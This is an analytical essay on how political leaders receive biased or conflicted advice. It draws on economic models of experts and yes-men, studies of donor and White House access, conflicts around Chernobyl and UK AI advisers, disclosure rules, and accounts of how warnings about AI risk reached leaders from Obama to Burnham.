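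*A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 2001) examines a leader who consults two perfectly informed experts, one after the other, when nobody can check the facts. If both experts are biased in the same direction, the leader can learn no more from the two of them than from the less biased one alone. If they are biased in opposite directions, consulting both always helps, and allowing rebuttal can bring out the whole truth. The model assumes that both experts know the same facts, so two advisers with the same interest can still be worth hearing if each has seen different evidence.

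Reagan got little of either benefit from the Joint Chiefs, who all endorsed the same briefing on missile defence, or from the High Frontier Panel, which left its members' disagreements out of its recommendations. Eisenhower was luckier because the Air Force, which was promoting a rival missile defence, cast doubt on the Army's. Opposed interests help a leader only if advisers from both sides are present and willing to argue.

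*Advocates* (Dewatripont and Tirole, 1999) argues that opponents are also useful because they work harder. Suppose one investigator must look for evidence both for and against a policy, and earns a reward only if the leader changes course. Evidence found on both sides would cancel out, and the effort would be wasted. Two advocates with opposite causes avoid this problem because each gains by finding more evidence for one side. Advocates will hide whatever hurts their case, so the leader needs both of them and some way to catch forgeries.

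Adding a second adviser can also make the first less honest. *The Choice of Political Advisors* (Migrow, Park and Squintani, 2025) models a leader who can consult a loyal adviser with poorer information, a biased expert with better information, or both. The leader and each adviser have all seen a separate yes-or-no sign of how severe a problem is. An adviser who lies shifts the leader's estimate by a fixed amount, and gains from lying only if the adviser's bias is more than half of that shift. If all the signs are equally reliable, a lone adviser can shift the estimate by 0.25 and will be honest up to a bias of 0.125. When another honest adviser also speaks, each report counts for less, so the shift falls to 0.2 and the limit to 0.1. An expert with a bias of 0.11 would therefore tell the truth as the only adviser, but not when another honest adviser is also consulted.

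A leader with a loyal adviser and a biased expert should consult both when the expert's bias is small. When the bias is somewhat larger, it can be better to drop the loyal adviser to keep the expert honest. When it is very large, the leader should rely on the loyal adviser. A real president would find this hard to apply, because nobody can measure bias precisely, but it does suggest that adding people to a meeting can make the advice worse.

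### Advisers who repeat the leader's opinion

An adviser with no stake in a technology may still want to please the leader. *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (Prendergast, 1993) traces this problem to how employers judge work. As Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* explains, a boss has a rough estimate of some number and pays an employee to find a better one. If nobody learns the true answer, the boss can judge the employee's estimate only by how close it is to the boss's own. The employee therefore has a reason to report what the boss probably thinks.

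If an adviser's tests put a risk at 70 out of 100, but the adviser has heard that the president would say 30, reporting 35 will make the adviser look competent. It will also make the president more confident, because two estimates that seem independent agree. Warnings about new technologies are especially vulnerable to this distortion because it may take years to find out who was right.

Prendergast's remedy is to weaken the rewards, which protects honesty but gives employees less reason to work hard. Ewerhart and Schmitz, in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, show that a well-designed contract can secure both honesty and effort. This is of limited use to a president, whose advisers have no such contract and mainly want access and influence. Asking for advice before giving an opinion is easy, but it only works if the adviser cannot guess the opinion. George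 Keyworth already knew what Reagan wanted when he put aside his doubts about missile defence in 1983. Prendergast would predict this, although Keyworth also had the new laser findings to consider.

### A chip seller and an AI developer

Suppose a company that sells AI chips tells a president that AI is safe, and a frontier AI developer tells the same president that it is dangerous. Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Dario Amodei of Anthropic are real examples, but the numbers below are not estimates about either man.

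The seller's interest is fairly clear, because restrictions on AI would probably reduce chip sales. The president can treat the seller like Calvert's optimist, whose reassurance lowers the chance of danger from 20% to 11%. The developer's interest is harder to judge. A warning may frighten customers and lead to rules the developer must obey. If so, the warning goes against the developer's interest and raises the chance of danger to 86%. But the developer may want rules it can afford and its smaller rivals cannot, and a warning also advertises how powerful its product is. In that case the developer is more like the alarmist, and the warning raises the chance only to 33%.

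Before hearing a developer's warning, a president may think it equally likely that the developer wants rules that hurt rivals or is reluctant to warn at all. The first kind of developer warns much more often, so the warning should raise the president's estimate that the developer is the alarmist from 50% to 84%. The chance that the warning is true is then 42%, rather than the roughly 60% the president would get by still treating the two motives as equally likely.

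| How the president reads the developer | Chance of danger after the developer's warning | Chance after the seller's reassurance as well |
|---|---|---|
| Speaking against interest | 86% | 76% |
| Seeking rules that hurt rivals | 33% | 20% |
| Equally likely to be either | 42% | 27% |

If the developer is an alarmist, the two statements cancel out and the president is back at 20%, but if the developer is speaking against interest, the seller's reassurance barely changes the president's estimate. These figures hold only if the seller and the developer reached their views separately. If both relied on the same published tests, the president would learn less from hearing both.

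The developer's motives may also be mixed. A company might exaggerate the danger of its rivals' models and play down the danger of its own, so a president should look at what it asks for as well as what it says. A request for rules that would burden the developer more than its competitors fits sincere concern, while a request for rules that would mostly burden smaller companies fits self-interest. Neither is proof, because a sincere developer might propose a rule that also helps its business.

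The president can avoid some of this guesswork by asking for evidence. If a developer shows officials the results of its safety tests and lets them repeat the tests, its motive matters much less. A forecast of what AI will be able to do in five years is different, because nobody can check it in time. The chip seller does not train the models and may have no test results to hide, so the president can learn little from its silence about them.

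## Who gains from access, and can official bodies be captured too?

In 2013 a campaign group asked 191 congressional offices for meetings. Senior staff were more than three times as likely to attend when the group described its guests as political donors. Access can also be worth a lot to American companies, whose shares have tended to rise slightly after their executives visited the White House.

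Official bodies can also be influenced in this way. Before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, Anatoly Aleksandrov headed both the Soviet Academy of Sciences and the institute that was scientific adviser on the reactor. Disclosure rules help the public spot such conflicts of interest on a committee, but they barely apply to private conversations.

### Money, outlook and information

Capture by money is the easiest form to recognise. An adviser may own shares in the companies concerned, or a politician may need their donations. openDemocracy's *No 10 advisor involved in AI policy has financial interests in AI* reported that Varun Chandra, who advised the British prime minister Keir Starmer on business, held top-level meetings on AI policy while he had a stake in a $50 million fund that had backed several AI firms. This is a conflict of interest, but it would be capture only if the stake changed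 his advice, which the article does not show.

An official body can be captured by a shared outlook without anyone being paid. People who have spent their careers in the same field often share its assumptions about which risks are serious. The members of the President's Science Advisory Committee did not stand to get rich when they supported a new particle accelerator under Eisenhower, but many of them were physicists and may have found the case for more physics unusually easy to accept.

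Officials can also be captured because they depend on an industry for information. An official with no shares or friends in the industry may still have to repeat what companies report, because nobody else has the facts.

These problems need different remedies. An adviser who sells their shares in a company will still think like the people who work there. Adding members from other fields broadens a committee's outlook, but the whole committee will be misled if it relies on the same company's test results. To avoid that, the committee needs the power to demand the data or run its own tests.

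### Do donors get better access?

Donors tend to give to politicians who already agree with them, and politicians like to meet people who agree with them, so donors might get more meetings even if their money made no difference. Kalla and Broockman, in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*, avoided this problem by running an experiment. They worked with CREDO Action, a liberal group campaigning for a bill to ban a chemical. In each of 191 congressional districts, about a dozen CREDO members who had donated to political campaigns agreed to meet their representative's office. All the representatives belonged to the same party, and none had yet cosponsored the bill.

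CREDO Action emailed the offices to ask for the meetings. It told 64 of them, chosen at random, that the guests were "active political donors", and the other 127 that they were "concerned constituents". The emails were otherwise the same.

| Most senior person the guests met | Described as constituents | Described as donors |
|---|---|---|
| The representative or the chief of staff | 2.4% of offices | 12.5% of offices |
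| Anyone senior, including the two above | 5.5% | 18.8% |
| Anyone at all | 56.7% | 51.6% |

Donors were no more likely to get a meeting, but they met more important people. The percentages in the top row represent only three and eight offices, so the size of the effect is uncertain, but chance alone would produce a gap this large less than 1% of the time.

The emails did not say that the guests had given to that particular representative. A large donor who knows a politician personally probably gets more access than these guests did. But some offices may have taken the word "donors" as a sign that the group cared more about the bill, and responded to that rather than to the money.

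The experiment provides little evidence about whether access changes policy. Only nine representatives cosponsored the bill during the study, and the share who did so was the same in both groups.

Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez, in *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, tested how municipalities in five US states complied with freedom of information requests and did not find a similar effect. The two results are compatible, because officials have a legal duty to answer a records request but can choose whom to meet. A head of government has less time than a member of Congress and more people asking for it, so donations could matter more at that level, but neither experiment tested this.

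### What is a White House visit worth?

Brown and Huang (2020), in *All the president's friends*, matched White House visitor logs to share prices. They identified 2,401 White House meetings from 2009 to 2015 between federal officials and executives of companies in the S&P 1500, a broad index of American shares. Most were not with the president. Conversable Economist's *Corporate Benefits from White House Visits* (2017) reports that an earlier version of the study covered 2,286 visits, of which just over 100 were with Barack Obama.

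In a typical year, about 11% of the companies had an executive visit the White House. They were mostly large and together made up about 40% of the total market value. Companies that had given more to Obama's campaigns, spent more on lobbying or held more government contracts were more likely to get a meeting.

The researchers measured how much more the shares rose than normally expected, from the day before a meeting to ten days after it. The average extra gain was 0.38%, or $38 million for a company worth $10 billion. It was 0.51% for companies that had given more to Obama than to his opponent, and 0.27% for the others.

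Executives might have tended to visit when good news was already on its way, which could also explain the gains. Two further results from Brown and Huang make this less likely to be the whole explanation. Shares also rose when the White House published the logs, especially if the press had not already reported the visit. And in the three days after Donald Trump's election in 2016, shares in companies that had had access to Obama's White House fell about 0.7% behind those of similar companies. The researchers allowed for differences in donations, lobbying and government contracts, but some of these companies may have expected to suffer from Trump's policies as well as from the loss of their contacts.

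Companies with access also won more government contracts after the meetings than comparable companies did, and there was some evidence that regulators treated them more favourably. The logs do not record what anyone said, so an executive might have asked for a favour or told officials something useful, and investors could have welcomed either. The study is therefore good evidence that access is profitable, but not that it made the government's decisions worse.

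### How often do technology companies meet ministers?

Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counted 42 cases of AI-related lobbying of British ministers, Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament in 2022, and almost 500 in 2025. Much of this increase must reflect the growth of AI, since ministers would have been negligent to ignore it.

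Of the 103 AI-related meetings reported in Scotland since 2022, 63% promoted wider use of AI or the infrastructure it needs, while 9% discussed its risks. The rest were neutral. Transparency International campaigns for stricter lobbying rules, but its figures come from official records. They suggest that a politician who learned about AI only from lobbyists would have roughly seven meetings promoting its expansion for each one that discussed its risks.

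Tech.eu's *UK Tech Minister "too cosy" with Google and Amazon* (2025) found that Peter Kyle, then the British technology minister, had 15 meetings with seven American companies or their representatives in the first three months of 2025, up from ten in the previous quarter. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia.

Google and its subsidiaries have had 302 meetings with EU politicians and officials since the 2024 European election, Apple has had 257 and Amazon 239, according to a Financial Times analysis cited in *Big Tech satsar miljoner på att påverka EU* (Andersen, 2026). The analysis found that each of the three had more meetings than any single European company.

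American lobbying reports are more useful for tracking spending than access. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports that Meta spent $5.9 million on lobbying in Washington in the third quarter of 2026, more than any other large technology company. That figure does not show how often Meta's executives spoke to the president.

### Chernobyl and the Academy of Sciences

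The Soviet nuclear industry controlled much of the advice about its own safety, even though it had no shareholders or campaign donors. Aleksandrov had led the country's reactor development, and he headed the Kurchatov Institute during his 12 years as president of the Academy of Sciences, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A. Alexandrov; Led Soviet Reactor Program*. The institute was the official scientific adviser on the RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl on 26 April 1986. A Soviet leader who wanted a second opinion on the institute's advice would naturally have turned to the Academy, which Aleksandrov also led.

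The Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, discussed the accident on 3 July. Two accounts of the meeting are available in English: the Politburo's working record (CC CPSU Politburo, 1986) and *Chernyaev's Notes from the Politburo Session* (Chernyaev, 1986), by an aide to the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev.

Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, blamed the operators first. They had switched off safety systems and broken several rules during a test. But he said flaws in the design had turned their mistakes into the worst accident in the industry's history. When cooling water turned to steam, the nuclear reaction sped up, and this effect was twice as strong as the designers had predicted. The control rods, which were supposed to slow the reaction, could briefly speed it up as they entered the reactor. Nuclear Engineering International reports that the reactor's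 documents contained no warning to operators that the emergency system could have the opposite of its intended effect.

Some specialists had known about the danger. One Politburo member asked Gennady Shasharin, the energy official in charge of nuclear plants, whether he had known the reactor was unreliable. Shasharin replied, "Yes, but you will not find it in the papers." He said there had been great resistance, and that Aleksandrov and the Academy had been opposed. Valery Legasov, another member of the Academy, told the meeting that the reactor's weak spot had been known for 15 years, according to a shorter extract from the CC CPSU Politburo record. Legasov accepted some of the blame. Gorbachev reminded the meeting that he had signed an article in Pravda describing the nuclear industry as a benchmark of safety.

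Money played some part in this, because the plant's director received double pay for meeting his electricity quota. A shared outlook probably mattered more. Shcherbina said officials had thought the safety question was settled, and pointed to a publication in which the Kurchatov Institute had told them so.

The safety regulator could not provide much of a check. The government had created it only three years earlier from a unit of the ministry responsible for the reactor's design, the Ministry of Medium Machine Building. Even after the accident, outsiders had trouble getting information. The chairman of a later investigation told Nuclear Engineering International that the Kurchatov Institute and the design bureau had refused to give him the data recorded by the reactor's control devices.

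Nikolai Dollezhal had given one public warning, a 1979 article in the party journal Kommunist that argued against building nuclear plants in densely populated areas. Officials dismissed his concerns, and Gorbachev complained that people had "gagged" him. But Dollezhal was also the RBMK's chief designer, and the investigation held him partly responsible for its flaws. He therefore had a strong interest in defending the reactor's design, even though he could criticise where the industry put its plants.

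Everyone at the meeting had a reason to blame someone else. Shasharin's ministry ran the plant, so he gained by drawing attention to the scientists. Gorbachev said that the party leadership could have prevented the accident if it had received correct information in time. This claim helped the leaders who had allowed the industry to supervise itself. In an interview with the magazine Ogonek, Aleksandrov blamed the plant's managers for hiring an organisation with no nuclear experience to plan the test.

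The investigation supports Aleksandrov on the test, but this does not excuse the earlier advice. Better managers might have avoided the accident, but the reactor would still have been unsafe. Gorbachev told the scientists and ministers that they had expected the leadership "to look up to you as if you were gods", and blamed the disaster partly on a monopoly in science and industry.

### A vaccine company at the 1998 roundtable

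Clinton's roundtable on biological weapons in April 1998 had a more ordinary conflict of interest. The White House list of outside experts included Thomas Monath, the vice president of OraVax, a vaccine developer. On 22 May, six weeks after the meeting, Clinton announced that the government would stockpile vaccines for civilians, according to Gay Today. OraVax stood to gain from such a policy, and in 2000 it won a $343 million government contract to produce a new smallpox vaccine.

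This does not show that Monath gave bad advice. He had worked on infectious diseases for the government and the Army, so he was an obvious person to invite, and his employer's name was on the published list. The contract came more than two years later, after the danger had become a much higher priority in Washington.

Excluding him might not have changed much. The other six experts shared much the same view, and most of them did not work for a company that could sell the government a vaccine. Wright describes a "bandwagon" for defence against biological terrorism that drew in scientists, security experts, politicians and the media as well as the biotechnology industry.

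### Who else knows the technology?

Keeping out people who work in an industry also means losing much of what they know. Kyle, the British minister, defended his meetings with technology companies by saying, "That's how you deliver value for the public", according to City AM's *Peter Kyle hits back at claims Labour is too close*. A minister who refused to meet AI developers would probably judge their products badly.

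Efim Slavsky, the minister responsible for Soviet reactor design, made a similar point to the Politburo. He accepted that people could have different opinions, but said the country also had "real scientists who are competent in these issues". He was defending a dangerous reactor, so the argument can clearly be abused. But Chernobyl partly supports it, because the people who had known about the reactor's weak spot were specialists inside the industry, and a committee of outsiders might never have found it.

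The Politburo needed specialists who could disagree with Aleksandrov without risking their careers. Some people in the industry were willing to criticize it. Viktor Sidorenko, a senior official at the regulator, wrote after the accident that the reactors would fall short of modern international standards even if engineers rebuilt them. Slavsky's deputy reasonably replied that the Politburo needed to hear this from other scientists too, but hearing from them would have been more useful before the explosion.

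A government can also separate the people who supply facts from the people who make the recommendation. Company experts would explain the technology and answer questions, and a panel with no financial interest in the technology would write the advice. This reduces capture by money, but the panel will still depend on the companies for information unless it can check their claims.

### What the disclosure rules miss

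The main disclosure rules cover different kinds of contact:

| Rule | What it can make public | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) | Members, meetings and papers of committees that include outsiders | Individual advice, and groups made up only of officials |
| White House visitor logs | Who visited, and whom they came to see | Calls, messages and meetings elsewhere |
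| British lists of ministers' meetings | Minister, date, organisation and a short purpose | Impromptu calls, emails, WhatsApp messages and most special advisers' meetings |
| Scottish lobbying register | Lobbying in person or by video | Calls without video, and meetings with senior civil servants |
| EU register and meeting lists | Lobbyists' spending and commissioners' planned meetings | Spontaneous or purely social encounters |

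FACA's rules on balance and openness apply only when the government wants a group's collective advice. An official can avoid them by consulting people one at a time, or by inviting several people to give their individual opinions without asking them to agree.

Lawsuits over Vice President Dick Cheney's energy task force tested the exemption for groups of officials. George W. Bush created the task force in 2001, made Cheney its chair, and appointed only government officials to it. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, and Judicial Watch, a conservative legal group, sued for its records, arguing that energy executives and lobbyists had taken part so fully that they were members in practice.

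In *Cheney v. United States District Court* (2004), the Supreme Court sent the case back to the appeals court without deciding whether the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA) applied. The appeals court ended the case the following year, ruling that an outsider counts as a member of a group only if that person has a vote or a veto over its decisions. A lobbyist who has neither can therefore attend meetings and help shape the group's report without making the group subject to FACA.

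The Federal Advisory Committee Act is harder to avoid when outsiders write the advice themselves. The Energy Department had five researchers who doubted mainstream climate science write a report in private, and in January 2026 a federal judge ruled that this violated the act. By then the department had published the report and disbanded the group.

Financial conflicts fall under a separate law. Many outside advisers serve as "special government employees", who normally work for the government for no more than 130 days a year. They may not take part in matters that affect their own finances unless they have a waiver, which doesn't reduce any bias in their advice. The official who appoints a FACA committee member can grant a waiver by certifying that the government's need for the person outweighs the conflict. PCAST members have received waivers, as has David Sacks, who advised Trump on AI.

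Presidents decide whether to publish White House visitor logs. Trump closed the logs to the public in April 2017, and his communications director cited national security and privacy. As a result, nobody could do a thorough version of Brown and Huang's study for his first administration, according to Financial Advisor's *Visiting the White House Can Boost Your Stock Price*.

British ministers have to disclose their meetings, but the entries are often vague. The technology department's list for the end of 2025 describes minister Liz Kendall's meeting with Microsoft as an "introductory meeting to discuss UK Tech landscape" (DSIT, 2026). Britain's register of lobbyists covers only those who work for paying clients, so a company's own staff do not have to join it. Transparency International UK found that at most 4% of the organisations in departments' meeting lists were on the register.

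Special advisers do not have to declare their contacts with lobbyists, although a department will list a meeting if a minister was also there. Transparency International cites a Guardian report from May 2026 that Chandra had held 16 undisclosed meetings with large American technology companies. This gap matters because an adviser who sees the prime minister regularly may have more influence than a junior minister whose meetings are public.

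Freedom of information requests sometimes fill the gaps. One request revealed that Palantir had used WhatsApp to lobby a health minister about applying its software to patients' records. Another led DSIT (2025) to release parts of the briefings that officials had prepared for Kyle's meetings with technology companies. A briefing is more informative than a one-line entry, but it shows only what officials expected to discuss. In Germany, members of parliament used a formal question to make the government list its contacts with 11 technology companies, and the Bundestag published the answer.

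Governments can also refuse to disclose details of such contacts. Apple's chief executive, Tim Cook, wrote to the Irish prime minister after they met at the World Economic Forum in January 2026. The Irish government withheld details of their correspondence on security grounds, according to The Irish Times' *Details of Taoiseach’s correspondence with tech giant Apple withheld on security grounds* (2026).

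In the EU, companies must join the lobbying register before they can meet a commissioner, and commissioners publish their planned meetings. Prime ministers and presidents set the EU's overall direction in the European Council, but they follow their own countries' rules on meeting companies.

Almost none of these rules would reveal a private call from a company's chief executive to a president or prime minister. If the same executive joined PCAST, the public would learn about the appointment and could read the council's final reports. Stricter rules for committees could therefore backfire if leaders who found them inconvenient sought advice in private calls instead.

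## How did AI risk reach Biden and leaders in London, Brussels and Beijing?

Andy Burnham, the British prime minister, heard about the risks of AI through both personal contacts and an official advisory body in one weekend. On Saturday 28 November 2026 he spoke to the heads of two frontier developers, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The government's AI Security Institute warned him in a letter dated the next day that AI might advance faster than people's ability to control it.

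Joe Biden also heard from company executives and official advisers over several months in 2023. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, took a forecast about AI from statements by three chief executives. In China, a professor led a session on AI for Xi Jinping and the rest of the Politburo, but most of what outsiders know about the session comes from the state news agency.

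### Musk's meeting with Obama

Elon Musk wrote in April 2023 that he had used his only one-on-one meeting with Barack Obama during Obama's presidency to encourage AI regulation, not to promote Tesla or SpaceX (Fortune, 2023). He later told a federal jury in Oakland, California, that the meeting took place in 2015 and that he "spent an hour" on the dangers of AI, according to Kastle FM's *Elon Musk says you can trust him on AI*. He said hardly anyone was using AI at the time.

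The two versions agree, but both come from Musk, who was trying to convince the jury that he was serious about AI safety. Neither shows that Obama acted on the warning. Musk's request was also harder to meet than Einstein's request to Roosevelt in 1939. Roosevelt could appoint a committee within days, but rules for a technology that few people used would have needed support from officials and legislators who had no reason yet to worry about it.

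On 13 September 2023, Musk went to the White House to discuss AI but met senior aides instead of Biden, with whom he had a tense relationship, according to Fortune (2024). He had visited several times under the previous two presidents, but this was his first visit since Biden took office.

### What Biden heard in 2023

Fortune (2023) reported that PCAST, Biden's science and technology advisory council, focused on AI at two meetings and the Cabinet discussed it at two more. Biden also questioned technology executives and civil society advocates at several gatherings. On 26 October he met his aides in the Oval Office to finalise an executive order on AI. The meeting was planned for 30 minutes but lasted 70, in a week that also included a mass shooting in Maine and the war between Israel and Hamas. Bruce Reed, the deputy chief of staff, said Biden was "as impressed and alarmed as anyone".

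White House staff gave these details as Biden was about to sign the order, when they had a strong incentive to present him as well prepared. The number of meetings is probably right, but it does not show which meetings changed his mind.

The best-known explanation is that Biden watched *Mission: Impossible — Dead Reckoning Part One* at Camp David. It opens with a rogue AI called the Entity sinking a submarine and killing its crew. Fortune (2023) reported that the film "helped inspire" him to sign the order. Reed, who watched it with Biden, said more cautiously that if Biden had not already been worried about AI, "he saw plenty more to worry about". This suggests that the film strengthened an existing concern, much as *The Cobra Event* did for Bill Clinton.

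Some of the scientists Biden met told him about AI's benefits. According to Fortune (2023), a Nobel Prize-winning physicist explained how AI might help explain the origins of the universe, and another scientist showed how it could model extreme floods. Other people may well have given Biden equally concrete accounts of the dangers, but the example his staff chose to repeat came from the film.

Biden signed the order on 30 October 2023, when Congress had only begun debating safeguards. It placed new requirements on leading AI developers. Donald Trump later revoked it. A president can act on advice by executive order much faster than Congress can pass a law, but the next president will hear from different people and can revoke the order just as quickly.

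### Sunak and the three chief executives

Rishi Sunak and Chloe Smith, the technology secretary, met Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic on 24 May 2023, according to *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), a joint statement by Sunak and the executives. The Inquirer's *UK to work with AI firms to ensure society benefits* (2023) reported that they discussed risks ranging from disinformation and national security to "existential threats", meaning threats to humanity's survival. They also discussed voluntary measures the companies were considering.

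Most private warnings to a leader leave no public record, so the statement is unusually useful. But the executives co-wrote it, so it shows what they and Sunak were willing to publish, which may differ from what they said in private.

Just over five months after the meeting, Britain had held an international AI Safety Summit and set up a permanent body, the AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). Matt Clifford, a technology investor, became Sunak's representative to the summit on 1 August. That role ended on 2 November, and he joined the institute's advisory board the next day.

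The executives were only partly responsible for Sunak's response, since he probably already took the subject seriously when he invited three competitors to the same meeting. They also had a reason to welcome a summit and voluntary measures, which would restrict them less than binding rules. But because the warning about human extinction came from people who sell the technology, Sunak could not easily dismiss it as the view of outsiders who did not understand it.

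### An adviser with nearly 500 investments

Clifford later advised Sunak's successor, Keir Starmer. He led a six-week review of AI's economic opportunities in the summer of 2024 and became the prime minister's AI Opportunities Adviser in January 2025. TechMarketView's *AI adviser Matt Clifford steps down from government role* (2025) reports that he left at the end of July for family reasons and credits him with an important part in setting up the AI Safety Institute.

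Clifford was also the chief executive of Entrepreneur First, a venture capital company he had co-founded. The government's register, *Matt Clifford's declared outside interests* (2025), lists about 40 direct investments and several funds. Democracy for Sale used a freedom of information request to obtain a fuller list, which showed interests in nearly 500 technology firms (*Revealed*). It had earlier reported that the public register left out a £40 million AI fund run by Hakluyt, an advisory company. This appears to be the fund in which Starmer's business adviser, Varun Chandra, held a stake. According to openDemocracy, Chandra chaired Hakluyt before he joined the government.

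The government appointed Clifford on the condition that he make no new investments in AI and stay out of decisions about public contracts. He also agreed to try to sell his shares in Faculty, an AI company, for no more than they were worth when he signed the agreement, and he sold all of them.

These conditions would have limited Clifford's chances to profit from a particular contract or piece of inside information, but they were less suited to general advice. He had to withdraw from discussing any matter in which he had a financial interest, and a policy to speed up the use of AI across the economy could affect hundreds of his companies at once. He could hardly have done the job if he had applied the rule strictly.

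Clifford stood to gain from the spread of AI, so his enthusiasm for its opportunities was weaker evidence than his support for an institute that looks for its dangers.

In 2026 Clifford took a job at Anthropic while he was chairing the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which spends public money on research. Officials learned of his plans on 31 July and agreed safeguards with him in August, according to a letter from the science minister, McDonald (2026). His new job became public on 2 September. Two days later Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, called it "a clear conflict of interest" in the committee's *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026). Clifford resigned from ARIA on 6 September but agreed to stay until November while the government looked for a successor.

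Officials had therefore judged the conflict manageable, and Clifford gave up the post only after the public heard about it. Onwurah described Clifford's new job at Anthropic as a global lobbying role. The company had hired someone who had advised two prime ministers and knew how the government made decisions on AI.

### Burnham's weekend in November 2026

Burnham's first plans for AI were mainly about growth. On 24 July 2026 he set up an AI Taskforce to improve public services and spread prosperity, according to the Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026). Its chairman, Patrick Vallance, had been the government's chief scientific adviser and would report directly to the prime minister. In the same announcement, the government moved the AI Security Institute into the prime minister's office.

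In September, the government gave the taskforce a security adviser, as the Cabinet Office announced in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). That month, a group of heads of state jointly called for control of frontier AI models. Responding for the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, Brakel wrote in *We must pressure AI companies* (2026) that companies should immediately limit recursive self-improvement, which means using AI to build better AI, eventually with little or no human involvement.

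On 28 November Burnham asked Amodei and Hassabis what they were seeing in their own research, how worried they were about the pace of progress and what governments should do, according to *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026). He planned to speak to Altman within days.

The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), told Burnham in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, and that there was evidence this was speeding up development. Their main warning, quoted by Self (2026) in *Burnham*, was that AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though they remained "highly uncertain". They found "no reliable evidence" that present safety techniques would be good enough for much more capable systems. They also warned that clear evidence of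 a sharp acceleration might appear only after it had begun.

The letter also gave Burnham measurements. The institute had found that the length of the cyber tasks AI could complete on its own was doubling every eight months. By February 2026 the doubling time had fallen to under five months, and the strongest models released since then were improving even faster, according to Woollacott (2026) in *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*. Task length would grow almost threefold in a year if it doubled every eight months, and more than fivefold if it doubled every five.

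On 30 November Burnham told a parliamentary committee that the world was approaching "a dangerous tipping point". He announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he would chair, and promised to put AI safety at the top of the agenda when Britain took over the G20 presidency in 2027. He also had the letter published.

Burnham's office attributed his conclusion to his conversations with both the institute and the executives, so it is unclear which mattered more. A third influence was a recent cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which Burnham believed AI tools had made possible. Eisenhower started listening to his scientists much more closely after Sputnik, and the attack may have made Burnham listen more closely to the institute. Unlike Sunak in May 2023, Burnham had a body of officials who had tested the models and could tell him whether the executives' answers were plausible.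 The institute is less able to assess recursive self-improvement, because much of the evidence is inside the companies.

### Von der Leyen's forecast

In a May 2025 speech on the EU budget, von der Leyen said that officials had once expected AI to approach human reasoning around 2050, but now expected this "already next year". The National (2025) reported that she based the claim partly on statements by Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. According to a letter of protest from scientists, reproduced in the Czech blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025), the Commission also named Amodei and Altman when, after a lengthy process, it disclosed her sources.

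Seventy-three scientists from Europe and North America signed the letter, which the Irish Council for Civil Liberties published on 10 November, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025). They called von der Leyen's statement "unscientific and inaccurate" and described the executives' claims as marketing driven by profit and ideology. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* reported that they asked her to withdraw the statement and seek impartial scientific evidence. A week later, Shrishak and Birhane (2025) put the number of signatories at more than 200. They argued that the same speculation had entered the plan for AI in Europe, in which the Commission expected the next generation of models to bring a leap in capabilities.

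The forecast has held up much better than the scientists expected, and calling it "inaccurate" now looks wrong. "Approach human reasoning" is too vague to test strictly, but by the end of 2026 AI models were helping to build their successors and completing long cyber tasks on their own.

The complaint about von der Leyen's evidence was stronger. All three executives gain when governments and investors expect rapid progress, so they might have made much the same forecast if progress had been slower. They had also seen results inside their companies that most of the signatories had not, so it made sense to consult them, and even more sense to ask them for data. The Commission already had a group of Chief Scientific Advisors who could have examined the claim before she made it.

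In 2026 von der Leyen again looked to business for advice, choosing Jim Hagemann Snabe, the chairman of the German industrial company Siemens, as the EU's first special envoy for industrial AI. Forty-one centre-left members of the European Parliament raised concerns about a conflict of interest, according to Euronews' *Von der Leyen's AI envoy pick draws conflict of interest questions* (2026). On 10 June a group of organisations asked her to revoke the appointment. Their letter, The Good Lobby's *Revoke the appointment of the AI Envoy* (2026), quotes a rule requiring commissioners to ensure that a special adviser's duties do not conflict with any outside activities. That rule sounds stricter than the British government's approach to Clifford, which was to accept a conflict and try to manage it.

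### What outsiders know about advice to Xi

A meeting led by Xi on 30 May 2023 called for better "security governance" of internet data and AI, according to The Hindu's *China warns of artificial intelligence risks, calls for beefed-up national security measures*. It mentioned AI alongside political security, which mainly means protecting the Communist Party's hold on power. Sunak had met the executives six days earlier, but Chinese state media reported a quite different risk.

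China's Politburo has held two study sessions on AI, in 2018 and on 25 April 2025. According to ChinaTalk, Politburo study sessions are regular two-hour meetings where the country's top leaders learn about a subject Xi considers a priority. Zheng Nanning, a professor at Xi'an Jiaotong University, led the 2025 session.

Xi's published remarks were mostly about competition. He wanted China to achieve superiority in AI, improve its own chips and software, and use AI to speed up scientific research. He also mentioned risks and called for new laws, regulations and monitoring, according to CSET's introduction to its translation of the official report, *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025). CSET is a research centre at Georgetown University.

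That report, from the state news agency Xinhua, is the most extensive public account of the session, according to DigiChina's *Forum*. It records what the Party wanted people to know. Xi's conclusions do not show whether Zheng persuaded him of anything or whether Xi had settled his views beforehand. Because Xi chooses the subjects, a study session can teach him more about a danger he already cares about but is a poor way to alert him to a new one. Any scientist who has warned Xi privately about AI may have influenced him more than Zheng did, or not at all.

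### Which risks reached which leader

| Leader | Main known source | What the leader heard about | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | Musk, 2015 | The dangers of AI in general | No known result |
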